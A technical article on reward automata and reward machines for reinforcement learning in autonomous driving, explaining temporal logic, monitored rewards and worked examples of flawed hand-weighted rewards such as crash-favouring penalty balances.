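# Reward automata for reinforcement learning: encoding safety, progress and comfort as monitored rewards

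## What a reward automaton is

A reward automaton is a finite-state machine whose current state determines the reward a learning agent receives. It is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns to maximize the total. Someone has to write the rule that produces these rewards. The rule for a board game may take one line, such as plus one for a win, but a rule for driving a car is much harder to write because passengers want to arrive, be comfortable and, above all, avoid a crash, and these goals often conflict. A reward automaton splits the rule into a few states, such as "driving normally" and "too close to another vehicle", and gives each state its own reward.

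### Driving as a decision problem

The standard model of the agent's world is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) build one for a simulated car on a two-lane highway. Each state is a list of 29 numbers. Twenty-five give the position, speed and heading of the car and four surrounding vehicles, and the other four record the current lane, the target lane, the desired speed and whether the car is near the lane boundary. The agent has five actions: Faster, Idle, Slower, LaneLeft and LaneRight. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, including the effects of other drivers' behaviour. "Markov" means that these chances are assumed to depend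 only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule for acting: for every state, it gives a probability to every action. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a car that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 10. A collision penalty of 100 ten steps ahead reduces the current return by only about 35, so the discount factor affects how much a future crash counts against present progress. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state.

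### When the reward depends on the past

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves the estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

This works if the same action in the same state earns, on average, the same reward. Ordinary traffic rules break that assumption.

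*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car crossing a residential area in which some roads have priority. On an ordinary road, the car must stop at each intersection for exactly one time unit; on a priority road, it must not stop at all. It earns 1 if it reaches its destination without breaking a rule, and 0 otherwise. A car that has just arrived at an intersection on an ordinary road should stay there, but one that has already waited its time unit forfeits the reward by staying. Position and road are the same in both cases, so Q-learning stores a single value for staying that averages the two, and the policy cannot tell them apart either.

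A reward of this kind is non-Markovian, and the usual solution is to add the missing history to the state. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) illustrate this in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* with a two-state world where the agent earns a reward only the first time a statement p becomes true. Adding one bit that records whether p has been true before turns the two states into four. Exactly one of the four carries the reward, so the reward now depends only on the current state.

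Choosing what to remember is hard. Thiébaux and colleagues note that building the expanded process by hand can be very difficult, and that its size affects how well many solution methods perform. Too little memory can prevent learning. In the residential-area task, Xu and colleagues gave one baseline learner extra bits recording which events had occurred so far, but its reward was still near zero after as many as two million training steps. Their own method, which built an automaton during training, reached optimal policies within 100,000 steps. A plausible reason is that a bit for "has stopped at an intersection" stays on after the first stop, so it doesn't help at the second. Their method also reused each experience across all the automaton's states, so better memory may not explain all of the difference in performance.

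### Conditions and temporal operators

An automaton reads conditions, also called predicates, rather than the 29 numbers of the highway state directly. A condition is a statement that is true or false of the current situation, such as "the nearest obstacle is more than six metres away". A program called the labelling function takes one step of experience (the old state, the action and the new state) and returns the set of conditions that hold. In the residential-area task, for example, the label for stopping holds exactly when the action is "stay" and the car is at the entrance to an intersection.

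Programmers usually write the labelling function by hand. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that most work treats it as a black box, which makes errors more likely and the logic built on it harder to interpret. If the function measures distance wrongly, the agent gets the wrong reward even if the automaton is well designed.

Conditions describe one moment. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, joins moments together. Its best-known form is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Three of its operators do most of the work in driving:

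- Always: "The nearest obstacle is always more than six metres away."
- Eventually: "The car eventually reaches the goal area."
- Until: "The car stays behind the line until the light turns green."

"Until" is stricter than in everyday speech. The light must turn green at some step, and the car must be behind the line at every step before that. The other two operators can be defined with "until". "Eventually green" means "true until green", where "true" is a condition that always holds, and "always safe" means "not eventually unsafe".

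### From finite automaton to reward machine

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one initial state and a set of accepting states, and a transition function that determines the next state from the current state and the latest input. It reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts the sequence if it finishes in an accepting state. The current state is its only memory. When each symbol is a set of true conditions, the automaton can evaluate a drive. Software can translate an LTL formula over finite runs into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

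Acceptance is only a yes or a no, though, and a designer may want to reward different behaviour to different degrees. The reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore attaches rewards to the transitions. In its simple form it consists of four things, where P is the set of conditions and 2ᴾ is the collection of all subsets of P:

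- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial state;
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U, the transition function, which gives the next machine state;
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, the reward function, which gives a number.

Definitions vary in detail. In the 2018 original, δᵣ takes the old and new machine states and returns a reward function over the environment's states and actions, which in the simplest case is a fixed number. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, add terminal states, which end the task, and in the general version attach the reward function to the machine state instead of the transition. They point out that this needs fewer reward functions, one per state instead of one per transition, but that when rewards are plain numbers, putting them on transitions sometimes needs fewer states. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) still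 puts rewards on transitions and includes an accepting and a rejecting state.

A simplified stop rule shows the definition at work. Suppose each stop line lies a few metres short of its junction, so that the car's speed on entering does not reveal whether it stopped. There are two conditions, "halted" (the car is standing at a stop line) and "entering" (the car is driving into a junction), and they never hold together. The machine has two states, u₀ for "has not stopped" and u₁ for "has stopped". In u₀, "halted" moves the machine to u₁ with reward 0, and "entering" leaves it in u₀ with reward −10. In u₁, "entering" moves it back to u₀ with reward +1. In every other case the machine stays where it is and the reward is 0. Here is a run of five steps:

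| Step | What the car does | Condition that holds | Machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drives into a junction without stopping | entering | u₀ → u₀ | −10 |
| 2 | Drives on | none | u₀ → u₀ | 0 |
| 3 | Halts at the next stop line | halted | u₀ → u₁ | 0 |
| 4 | Rolls forward from the line | none | u₁ → u₁ | 0 |
| 5 | Drives into the junction | entering | u₁ → u₀ | +1 |

The condition is the same at steps 1 and 5, but the rewards differ by 11 only because the machine is in a different state. With γ = 0.9, the return is −10 + 0.9⁴, or about −9.34. The full residential-area rule needs four states: on a priority road, moving on an ordinary road, stopped on an ordinary road, and a dead end that the car enters after any violation and where it can earn no more reward.

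### The product state

To predict the reward, the agent has to see the machine state as well as the road. The environment state s and machine state u together form the product state (s, u), and a policy for a task with a reward machine chooses actions based on this pair. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that the pairs form an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the environment state changes with the same probabilities as before and the machine state changes according to δᵤ. Any policy has the same expected return in this process as in the original task, so a standard algorithm that finds optimal policies for ordinary Markov decision processes finds them here too. The state space is larger, however, and a four-state machine can turn 10,000 environment states into 40,000 pairs. If the designer leaves u out of the agent's input, the reward becomes unpredictable again, and the agent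 in the stop-line example cannot tell whether entering the junction will give a reward of −10 or +1.

A finite number of states also limits what the machine can remember. It can distinguish only histories that regular expressions (patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition) can describe. With four states, it can track whether a car has braked harshly zero, one, two, or three or more times, but it cannot keep an unlimited count. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) removes this limit by adding counters, and treats reward machines as a special case. The limit also disappears in principle when episodes have limited length. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that some automaton then reproduces any history-dependent reward with finitely many values. The proof gives a separate state to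 every time step of every possible run, so the resulting automaton can be impractically large.

Some driving automata hardly use their memory. The highway machine of Yan and colleagues has four states, one for each combination of keeping or changing lane and being at a safe or unsafe distance. The reward is the car's speed divided by its desired speed in the two safe states, and zero in the two unsafe ones. The current measurements and action determine the state, so by the results of Toro Icarte and colleagues, a machine with a single state could give the same rewards. The advantage of using four states is that an engineer can easily see that speed earns no reward at an unsafe distance, which is harder to see in a long formula.

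### Origin of the idea and the name

The idea of rewarding whole sequences of behaviour comes from automated planning. In *Rewarding Behaviors*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proposed assigning values to temporal logic formulas, and gave an algorithm that turns the resulting problem into an equivalent ordinary decision process. Thiébaux and colleagues later built a software platform for comparing such translations. This work assumed that the planner already had a model of the environment, including its probabilities, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has no such model and must learn from experience.

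The 2018 paper on reward machines brought automata to that setting. It argued that a person has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learner. The aim was faster learning, and the first examples were errands in a small grid of offices, such as fetching coffee without stepping on the decorations. Later work has widened the kinds of reward an automaton can produce. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) generates frequent, graded rewards from a logic with degrees of truth. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) adds clocks so that formulas can describe real-valued signals and real time.

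*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Gu, 2024) uses the name "reward automata" for a four-state design that ranks safety first, then progress, then comfort. Gu describes the design as similar to reward machines. He wants faster learning too, but also a reward that engineers can verify before training starts.

Other researchers use the name for an automaton that a program learns. The "finite reward automaton" of Xu and colleagues has finitely many reward values, and an algorithm infers it by querying the environment through the agent's own runs. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, describe reward machines as "specialized reward automata" and learn them from data without being given a list of conditions. In this work the reward already exists and the automaton reconstructs it, so a mistake shows up as soon as a predicted reward differs from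 an observed one. A designer who writes the automaton by hand gets no such warning, because the agent receives exactly the reward the automaton specifies, whether or not the designer intended it.

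## How hand-weighted driving rewards go wrong

Most designers of driving rewards don't use an automaton. They write one term for each goal, multiply each term by a number, and add up the results. With four goals, the reward at each step is

r = w₁ · r_safety + w₂ · r_progress + w₃ · r_comfort + w₄ · r_rules

The weights w₁ to w₄ represent how much each goal matters. Gu and others propose reward automata as an alternative to this kind of hand-weighted reward.

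### What the published terms reward

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into these four categories. It cites thirteen papers that add the terms without weighting them, which amounts to setting every weight to 1, and nine that use hand-tuned weights. A plain sum sets priorities unintentionally through its units, since a speed term in km/h counts 3.6 times as much as the same term in metres per second. The reviewers found no intuitive guidelines for choosing explicit weights, and they point out that the best values may change with the manoeuvre.

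Many of the individual terms have faults too. The simplest safety term is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. It penalizes a scrape at walking pace as much as hitting a pedestrian at speed, and gives no penalty for a near miss. Some designers make the penalty grow with the square of the speed, or add a penalty when the time to collision (the seconds left before impact if nobody changes speed) falls below a threshold. The reviewers recommend using both a collision penalty and a continuous measure of risk.

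Progress terms often reward speed or distance travelled, so a car can collect reward while driving away from its destination. Straight-line distance to the goal is also a poor measure of progress because roads bend, and the reviewers prefer distance along the route. Nine of the papers have no comfort term. Two penalize hard braking, which may be the only way to avoid a crash. None of the papers strictly enforces the speed limit. They apply a penalty that grows with the excess speed, and a large enough progress reward can outweigh it.

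The reward functions in five papers switch between values according to the situation, much as a reward automaton does. Abouelazm and colleagues think this works in simple scenarios but becomes unmanageable as the conditions multiply in realistic traffic. They still suggest reward machines as a starting point for rewards that adapt to context, but warn about over-engineering.

Summed rewards remain common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds terms for distance, speed, lane position and how the episode ends. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026) settled on 2 for obeying a traffic rule, −10 for unsafe behaviour and −50 for a collision after "empirical fine-tuning". An early version of their reward penalized the car for failing to brake within a set distance of a red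 light or pedestrian crossing. With a long distance the car stopped too early, and with a shorter one it learned to bypass the penalty and break the rule. They solved this by placing a virtual car at the stop line, so that stopping became ordinary car-following. Their final fast and comfortable drivers each completed 25 simulated test runs without a collision. Hand-tuning can produce a working policy, but 25 runs on one simulated road give little idea of how a car trained with the same weights would behave elsewhere.

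### Eight checks for an existing reward

A designer can find many of these faults without training anything. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) proposes eight checks and applies them to 19 papers, ten of them in detail. A reward that fails any of the first five checks is flawed, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for published driving rewards |
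|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a way of driving instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers had them |
| 2. Preference order | A worse drive with a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Driving pays even at an unacceptable crash rate | All 9 rewards failed |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one racing car kept to the track's centre at the expense of its racing line |
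| 5. Missing outcomes | Something that matters but has no term | All 10 rewards lacked at least one |
| 6. Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| 7. Trial and error | Weights tuned until the agent behaves well | All 8 teams that described their process did this |
| 8. Incomplete description | No stated discount, time step or ending rule | 9 of 10 papers left something out |

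Shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour, such as a penalty for changing lanes. Shaping is risky because the guidance is sometimes wrong, for instance when a lane change would take the car away from an erratic driver. Safe ways to shape rewards exist, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping separated the guidance from the true reward or discussed any guarantee.

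The second check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives perfectly until it crashes halfway to its destination. Anyone would prefer the first, but seven of the nine rewards give the second a higher return. One of the seven, the reward published with the widely used driving simulator CARLA, adds 1 per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 for moving fully into the other lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. Knox and colleagues calculate that, on a one-kilometre route, the car that crashes gets a return of about 501 and the parked car gets 0.

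The other two rewards pass that check, so the question for them is how much risk they make worthwhile. Knox and colleagues look for the probability of success p at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives −0.01 per step, +1 for arriving and −10 for a collision. The estimated returns are 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash halfway and −1 for sitting still until time runs out. Driving and sitting still have the same expected return when the probability of success is p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. Driving therefore has the higher expected return even if the car crashes on nearly one trip in six. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that crash rate means one collision every 0.11 km.

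The strictest of the nine rewards breaks even at one collision every 1.02 km, about 2,000 times the crash rate that Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. The ratio was 4,666 in their 2021 preprint, so the exact figure depends on the assumptions, but no plausible correction would make such a reward suitable for a real road. The comparison is a little unfair to some of the papers, because one of the nine rewards was for a racing game and the calculations ignore discounting, which nearly all the teams used in training.

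Mild collision penalties also have a practical purpose, because an untrained agent crashes so often that a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward with a realistic penalty, but starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the driving improves. They are also wary of tuning weights by trial and error, which probably removed the worst loopholes from the published rewards but can overfit the weights to one algorithm, training length and set of roads.

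The same risk calculation works for rewards that aren't sums. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for speed, lane position, time to collision and comfort, so that bad driving reduces the reward for progress. It scores driving in chunks of 32 steps, and a chunk with a collision gets −5 whatever else happened in it. This is an improvement, because a crash can never score better than standing still within a chunk. But if progress at the speed limit counts as 1 per step, a perfect chunk earns about 27.5 with the paper's discount of 0.99. Driving that results in either a perfect chunk or a crash then has a higher expected reward than standing still until the chance of a crash reaches about 85%. Reward lost after the crash would lower this figure, by an amount that depends on how long the drive continues.

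### The blocked road

Abouelazm and colleagues describe a failure that needs only two reward terms. When an obstacle permanently blocks the only road to the goal, the car drives into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

Suppose that waiting costs 1 per step, a crash costs 50 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting for ever then costs

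1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

so the optimal policy is to crash. It makes no difference if the obstacle is far away. If the car needs n steps to reach it and pays the same 1 per step on the way, the total cost is 100 − 50 · 0.99ⁿ, which is less than 100 for every n. The learning algorithm has made no mistake here, and more training would only make the crash more certain.

Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. If the obstacle moves away within 68 steps, the total penalty for waiting stays below 50 and the car earns more reward by waiting. At ten decisions per second, 68 steps is about seven seconds, so a designer who tests only shorter delays will see the car wait.

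If each step of waiting carries a penalty of c, the crash penalty has to exceed c / (1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999, perhaps to make the agent plan further ahead, raises this threshold from 100c to 1,000c. A crash penalty that is large enough for one discount factor can therefore be much too small for another. This is one reason it matters that so many papers leave out part of their specification. The same inequality constrains the penalties inside a reward automaton.

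The numbers in the example are realistic. Braoui and colleagues also use a discount of 0.99 and a collision penalty of 50, along with a penalty of 10 for stopping without a reason. If their software mistook a necessary stop for an unnecessary one, this term alone would add a discounted penalty of about 59 over six steps of waiting, more than the penalty for a collision. This comparison assumes that a collision ends the episode.

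### A careful set of weights, row by row

Gu's paper contains a more carefully built example. To have something to compare his four-state automaton with, Gu wrote this hand-weighted reward:

r = 10 · safe + (5 + 100 · goal) · progress + comfort

Each condition counts as 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. "Safe" means that the nearest obstacle is beyond a threshold distance, "progress" that the car has moved closer to its goal, "comfort" that it is not accelerating or turning too hard, and "goal" that it is in the goal area. The first three conditions can be true or false in eight combinations:

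| Safe | Progress | Comfort | Reward away from the goal | Reward at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 16 | 116 |
| yes | yes | no | 15 | 115 |
| yes | no | yes | 11 | 11 |
| yes | no | no | 10 | 10 |
| no | yes | yes | 6 | 106 |
| no | yes | no | 5 | 105 |
| no | no | yes | 1 | 1 |
| no | no | no | 0 | 0 |

Away from the goal, the rewards fall with each row down the table, in the order Gu wanted: safety first, then progress, then comfort. This works because each weight is larger than all the lower ones together (10 is more than 5 + 1, and 5 is more than 1). But an unsafe step with progress still earns up to 6, so the car gets a positive reward for driving too close to something, though a smaller one than for driving safely. There is also no separate collision term, so the car loses the same 10 points for hitting an obstacle as for coming slightly too near one.

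The order no longer holds at the goal. An unsafe arrival earns up to 106, while a safe step without progress earns at most 11. A safe arrival earns more than an unsafe one, at 116, so the problem arises when the safe route is blocked or slow. Suppose the car can either wait safely for n steps, earning 11n, or drive unsafely for n steps and arrive on the last one, earning 6n + 100. If we ignore discounting and any reward after step n, the unsafe drive earns more whenever n is less than 20.

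Raising the safety weight from 10 to 107 makes every safe row in the table score higher than every unsafe row, both at the goal and away from it, but unsafe driving can still increase the return, which adds up rewards over many steps. An unsafe step subtracts 107 and a step of progress adds 5, so an unsafe step that makes 22 more steps of progress possible increases the return. Whatever weight the designer chooses, enough progress will outweigh an unsafe step, and the table does not show how much is enough because it covers only single steps.

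Gu chose these weights by watching how his automaton behaved and checking formal queries against it. In his earlier attempts, the accumulated reward for progress had exceeded the punishment for unsafe situations. He expects that finding the weights by trial and error alone would have taken much longer. How the two rewards compare in training depends on much more than their order of priority.

### The best case for weights

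A weighted sum is easy to write, works with any learning algorithm and adds no machine state for the agent to track. In some systems the exact weights hardly matter. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a driving planner whose reward combines collisions, progress and comfort. On a benchmark of hard scenarios, changing the weights had a minor effect on performance, but removing whole terms, especially the progress term, lowered it noticeably. In more interactive traffic, removing the collision terms hurt performance more. A designer with a similar planner might reasonably spend more time choosing the right terms than tuning their weights.

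Weights can also follow from an explicit ranking. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, arrange their objectives in a graph of levels, inspired by an earlier method called Rulebooks that ranks driving rules by priority. They first scale the objectives to a common range, so that a weight means the same thing for each of them. The weight then depends only on the level:

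- Traffic rules cost 1 per step when the car violates one.
- Progress earns up to 1 per step, and a measure of collision risk has the same weight.
- Driving style, meaning the right speed and a central position in the lane, has a weight of 0.25.
- Comfort has a weight of 0.0625, which is 0.25 squared.

When an event ends the episode, a separate reward replaces this sum. The car receives 25 or 50 for reaching the goal, depending on its position in the lane. The penalty is 50 for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. Running out of time carries no penalty, so that the car does not learn to avoid long waits.

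This reward passes the blocked-road test, at least with a discount of 0.99. A stationary car loses 0.125 per step for being slower than the desired speed, a discounted total of 12.5 if it waits forever. Even the gentlest collision incurs a penalty of about 25. Both figures leave out the risk term, which depends on how close to the obstacle the car stops. The margin disappears at a discount of 0.995.

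The researchers trained three agents in CARLA, each with more of the reward than the last, and tested them at intersections without traffic lights. These are the averages over three traffic densities:

| Reward | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and progress | 27.3% | 53.3% | 19.2% |
| The same, plus style and comfort | 48.6% | 50.7% | 0.1% |
| The same, plus collision risk | 60.7% | 29.6% | 9.7% |

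The paper reports that its full reward reduces collision rates by 21% on average. This matches the fall of 21 percentage points from 50.7% to 29.6%, or about two fifths of the collisions. An increase in cars leaving the road offsets nearly half of that gain, a trade-off the researchers consider necessary for keeping a safe distance. The experiment is good evidence for including a risk term but much weaker evidence for deriving weights from a ranking, because all three agents used the same weighting scheme and none used hand-tuned weights. The scheme also needs some tuning, since the researchers set the factor of 50 for final events by experiment.

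The ranking also does not guarantee the order of priority. Traffic rules rank one level above progress, but both have a weight of 1. A car that runs a red light at its top speed of 6 metres per second earns 1 for progress, loses 1 for the violation and loses 0.0625 for exceeding the desired speed, for a net loss of 0.0625 per step. If it stops at the light, it loses 0.125 per step. Leaving risk and comfort aside, running the light gives the better reward at each step. Tests without traffic lights could not expose this.

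Giving progress a much smaller weight would restore the order, and Rulebooks often rank it last. Abouelazm and colleagues decided against this because an agent with too little reward for progress may learn to stay parked. Some safety terms strengthen the incentive to park. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision among the terms designers have used, and a car that never moves can collect it at every step. The weight on progress must therefore be large enough to get the car moving but small enough that the reward for progress never outweighs the penalty for a dangerous manoeuvre. A weighted sum may have no weight that meets both conditions.

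## Writing safety, progress and comfort as checkable conditions

A reward automaton can treat "too close to another vehicle" differently from "driving normally" only if a program can tell the two situations apart. The designer therefore starts by turning each goal into a condition that software can evaluate from the car's measurements. Gu uses three:

| Condition | True when | Setting |
|---|---|---|
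| Safe | The distance to the obstacle is greater than S · TD | S = 3 in his experiments |
| Progress | The distance to the goal area is smaller than at the previous reading | None |
| Comfort | Acceleration is below p₁ times its maximum, and turning speed is below p₂ times its maximum | 80% for both |

Gu counts a collision when the car is closer to an obstacle than the distance TD. If TD were two metres, the car would be unsafe within six metres of an obstacle, and Gu would count a collision within two metres.

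The progress condition requires the distance to shrink, so a car waiting at a red light fails it at every reading, although Gu's explanation mentions only a growing distance. The comfort condition sets upper limits but no lower ones. If the software records braking as negative acceleration, an emergency stop counts as comfortable, and so does a violent turn in whichever direction has a negative sign. Comparing absolute values with the limits would fix this. A designer can catch such mistakes early by testing each condition on a few invented situations.

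Checking the conditions also depends on how often the car takes readings. If two vehicles pass at a relative speed of 20 metres per second and readings are half a second apart, the vehicles move 10 metres relative to each other between readings. The labelling function may therefore miss the moment when they were too close. Gu uses a model checker to look for this problem before training.

### Different goals need different formulas

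The three goals concern whole drives, so they also need temporal operators. The car must "always" avoid collisions and "eventually" arrive. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers*, call these maintenance and achievement goals and combine them with "until", as in "no collision until the car reaches the goal".

The condition "eventually at the goal" is accurate but gives little guidance, because its status doesn't change until the car arrives. Requiring the car to get closer at every step would give more guidance, but stopping at a single red light would violate that rule for the whole drive. Gu's progress condition is a compromise that the automaton checks again at each reading.

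Neither "always" nor "eventually" captures comfort. Passengers want a smooth ride as much of the time as possible, but they will forgive one hard stop that avoids a crash. "Always comfortable" is false whether a drive has one hard stop or a hundred, and "eventually comfortable" is true after a single smooth moment. Nesting the operators doesn't help either, because "always eventually" only means "at the last step" on a finite run, as Adalat and Belardinelli point out.

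Plain temporal logic cannot express "as often as possible", because a formula is either true or false of a run and does not rank two runs that both violate it. The reward must therefore express this preference. If the agent receives a small reward for each comfortable step, its return grows with the number of such steps. Designers sometimes call safety, progress and comfort requirements "ensure", "achieve" and "encourage" requirements, respectively.

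### Verdicts partway through a drive

The agent needs rewards during the drive, before anyone knows how it will end. A monitor reads the run step by step and gives one of four verdicts on the formula:

- Temporarily true: the run so far satisfies the formula, but some continuation would violate it.
- Temporarily false: the run so far violates the formula, but some continuation would satisfy it.
- Permanently true: the run satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
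- Permanently false: the run violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

The condition "never a collision" is temporarily true until a collision makes it permanently false, while "eventually at the goal" is temporarily false until the agent reaches the goal, after which it is permanently true.

De Giacomo and colleagues propose attaching a reward to each verdict, which the agent receives at every step for as long as the verdict lasts. In their example, the formula "never p or eventually q" pays 1 when temporarily true, −1 when temporarily false and 10 when permanently true. It can never be permanently false, because q might still happen. Suppose that p means "the car pulls out to overtake" and q means "the car moves back into its lane":

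| Step | What the car does | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows a lorry | temporarily true | 1 |
| 2 | Pulls out | temporarily false | −1 |
| 3 | Passes the lorry | temporarily false | −1 |
| 4 | Moves back in | permanently true | 10 |
| 5 | Pulls out again | permanently true | 10 |

The reward stays at 10 in step 5, and would do so even if the car never moved back in, because a permanent verdict cannot change. An agent can exploit this. In an episode of 100 steps, a car that keeps to its lane earns 100. A car that pulls out at step 1 and moves back at step 2 earns −1 + 99 · 10 = 989, so the agent learns to pull out even when the road is empty.

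A designer could easily make this mistake, although De Giacomo and colleagues did not write the formula for overtaking. A better formula is "always, if the car pulls out, it eventually moves back in". This is temporarily true while the car is in its lane, temporarily false while it is out, and never permanently true or false. With the same numbers, the five steps earn 1, −1, −1, 1 and −1, and the unnecessary swerve lowers the return from 100 to 98.

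The extra verdicts do not make the automaton larger. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an automaton that tracks whether a formula is true already has enough states to distinguish all four verdicts.

Permanent verdicts suit collisions better than near misses. The condition "always more than six metres away" becomes permanently false the first time the gap is too small, and from then on the car gets the same reward whether it backs off or moves closer. One solution is to check the gap again at each reading, as Gu does. Another is to allow time for recovery. A German motorway rule in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) requires the car to restore a safe distance within a set time after another vehicle cuts in.

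### Measuring the margin

A verdict does not show whether the car kept its distance by ten metres or by ten centimetres. Robustness does. For the condition "x is greater than c", it is x − c, and for "x is less than c", it is c − x. Simple rules extend it to whole formulas:

- "A and B" has the smaller of the two values.
- "A or B" has the larger.
- "Not A" has the value of A with the sign reversed.
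- "Always A" has the smallest value of A at any step.
- "Eventually A" has the largest.

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. Suppose the gap to the car in front is 14, 9, 7 and then 12 metres. The margins over six metres are 8, 3, 1 and 6, so the robustness of "always more than six metres away" is the smallest margin, 1. If the third gap were 5 metres, the robustness would be −1.

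Researchers have used robustness as a reward since 2016, when Aksaray and colleagues combined it with Q-learning for tasks with finitely many states and actions. Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, extended the idea to continuous movement. They trained a robot arm to put bread in a toaster without hitting the toaster or the table, and to let go only once the bread was in the slot. The robot's only reward was the robustness of one formula, given at the end of each attempt. The resulting policy succeeded in all ten test trials, while a policy trained with a hand-weighted reward never learned when to open the gripper. An exhaustive search for weights was infeasible on a physical robot, so better weights might have reduced the difference.

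They attribute much of the success to the minimum in "and" and "always". At any moment the reward depends only on the worst term, so the agent works on improving that term. The minimum can also hide a shrinking safety margin. Suppose the formula is "the gap is over 6 metres and acceleration is under 4 m/s²", and the car accelerates at 2 m/s². The comfort margin is 2. With a gap of 20 metres the safety margin is 14, and with a gap of 8.4 metres it is 2.4. The robustness is 2 in both cases, so the car can give up more than half of its gap without losing any reward.

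This happens because the formula compares metres with metres per second squared. Dividing each margin by its threshold helps. Comfort becomes 0.5, safety falls from 2.33 to 0.4, and the robustness falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Li, Vasile and Belta warn that when terms have different scales, the agent may put all its effort into some of them. They rescaled theirs by hand.

The minimum has two other problems that rescaling does not solve. It does not rank the conditions by priority, so a large violation of comfort hides a smaller violation of safety. "Always" also takes the minimum over time, so after one bad moment, the rest of the drive can lower the robustness but not raise it.

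Huang and colleagues use robustness as the reward for three German motorway rules: keep a safe distance, stay in the rightmost lane at a no-overtaking sign, and do not drive faster than the traffic on the left. They consider true-or-false compliance too coarse, because drivers sometimes have good reasons for a small deviation, such as briefly speeding to avoid an obstacle. They train a separate network for each rule, partly to avoid having to weight the rules against each other.

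The method still needed weights. The reward for following a rule adds up over the remaining steps, so places near the destination, with few steps left, received lower values than places far from it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a progress reward with a weight of 8, compared with 10 for the rule. A planner that combines several of the networks also has to weight them against each other. The network for safe distance learned to predict returns well, but predictions for the rule about traffic on the left stayed erratic. The paper shows maps of the learned values but does not count violations, so it is unclear how many the method would prevent.

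### Monitors with graded conditions

Adalat and Belardinelli build graded conditions into the monitor itself. Their labelling function gives each condition a value between 0 and 1. The monitor stores the smallest value so far for "always" and the largest so far for "eventually" in registers, which are memory cells for numbers. At each step the agent receives a reward equal to the formula's current value multiplied by a weight, so it does not have to wait until the end of the run.

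The monitor adds up the rewards from several formulas unless a run violates a safety formula. After a violation, it gives a fixed reward of zero or less for the rest of the run, regardless of the other formulas, so their rewards can no longer offset the violation as they could in a weighted sum.

Their cart-pole task, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, shows how this works. The condition "balanced" has the value

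(0.209 − |angle|) / 0.209

with the angle in radians, so it is 1 when the pole is upright and 0 when it leans by about 12 degrees. A lean of 0.05 gives 0.76 and a lean of 0.15 gives 0.28. "Always balanced" has a weight of 4, so it pays 3.04 per step after the smaller lean and 1.13 after the larger one. If the pole then straightens, the reward stays at 1.13 because the register keeps the minimum.

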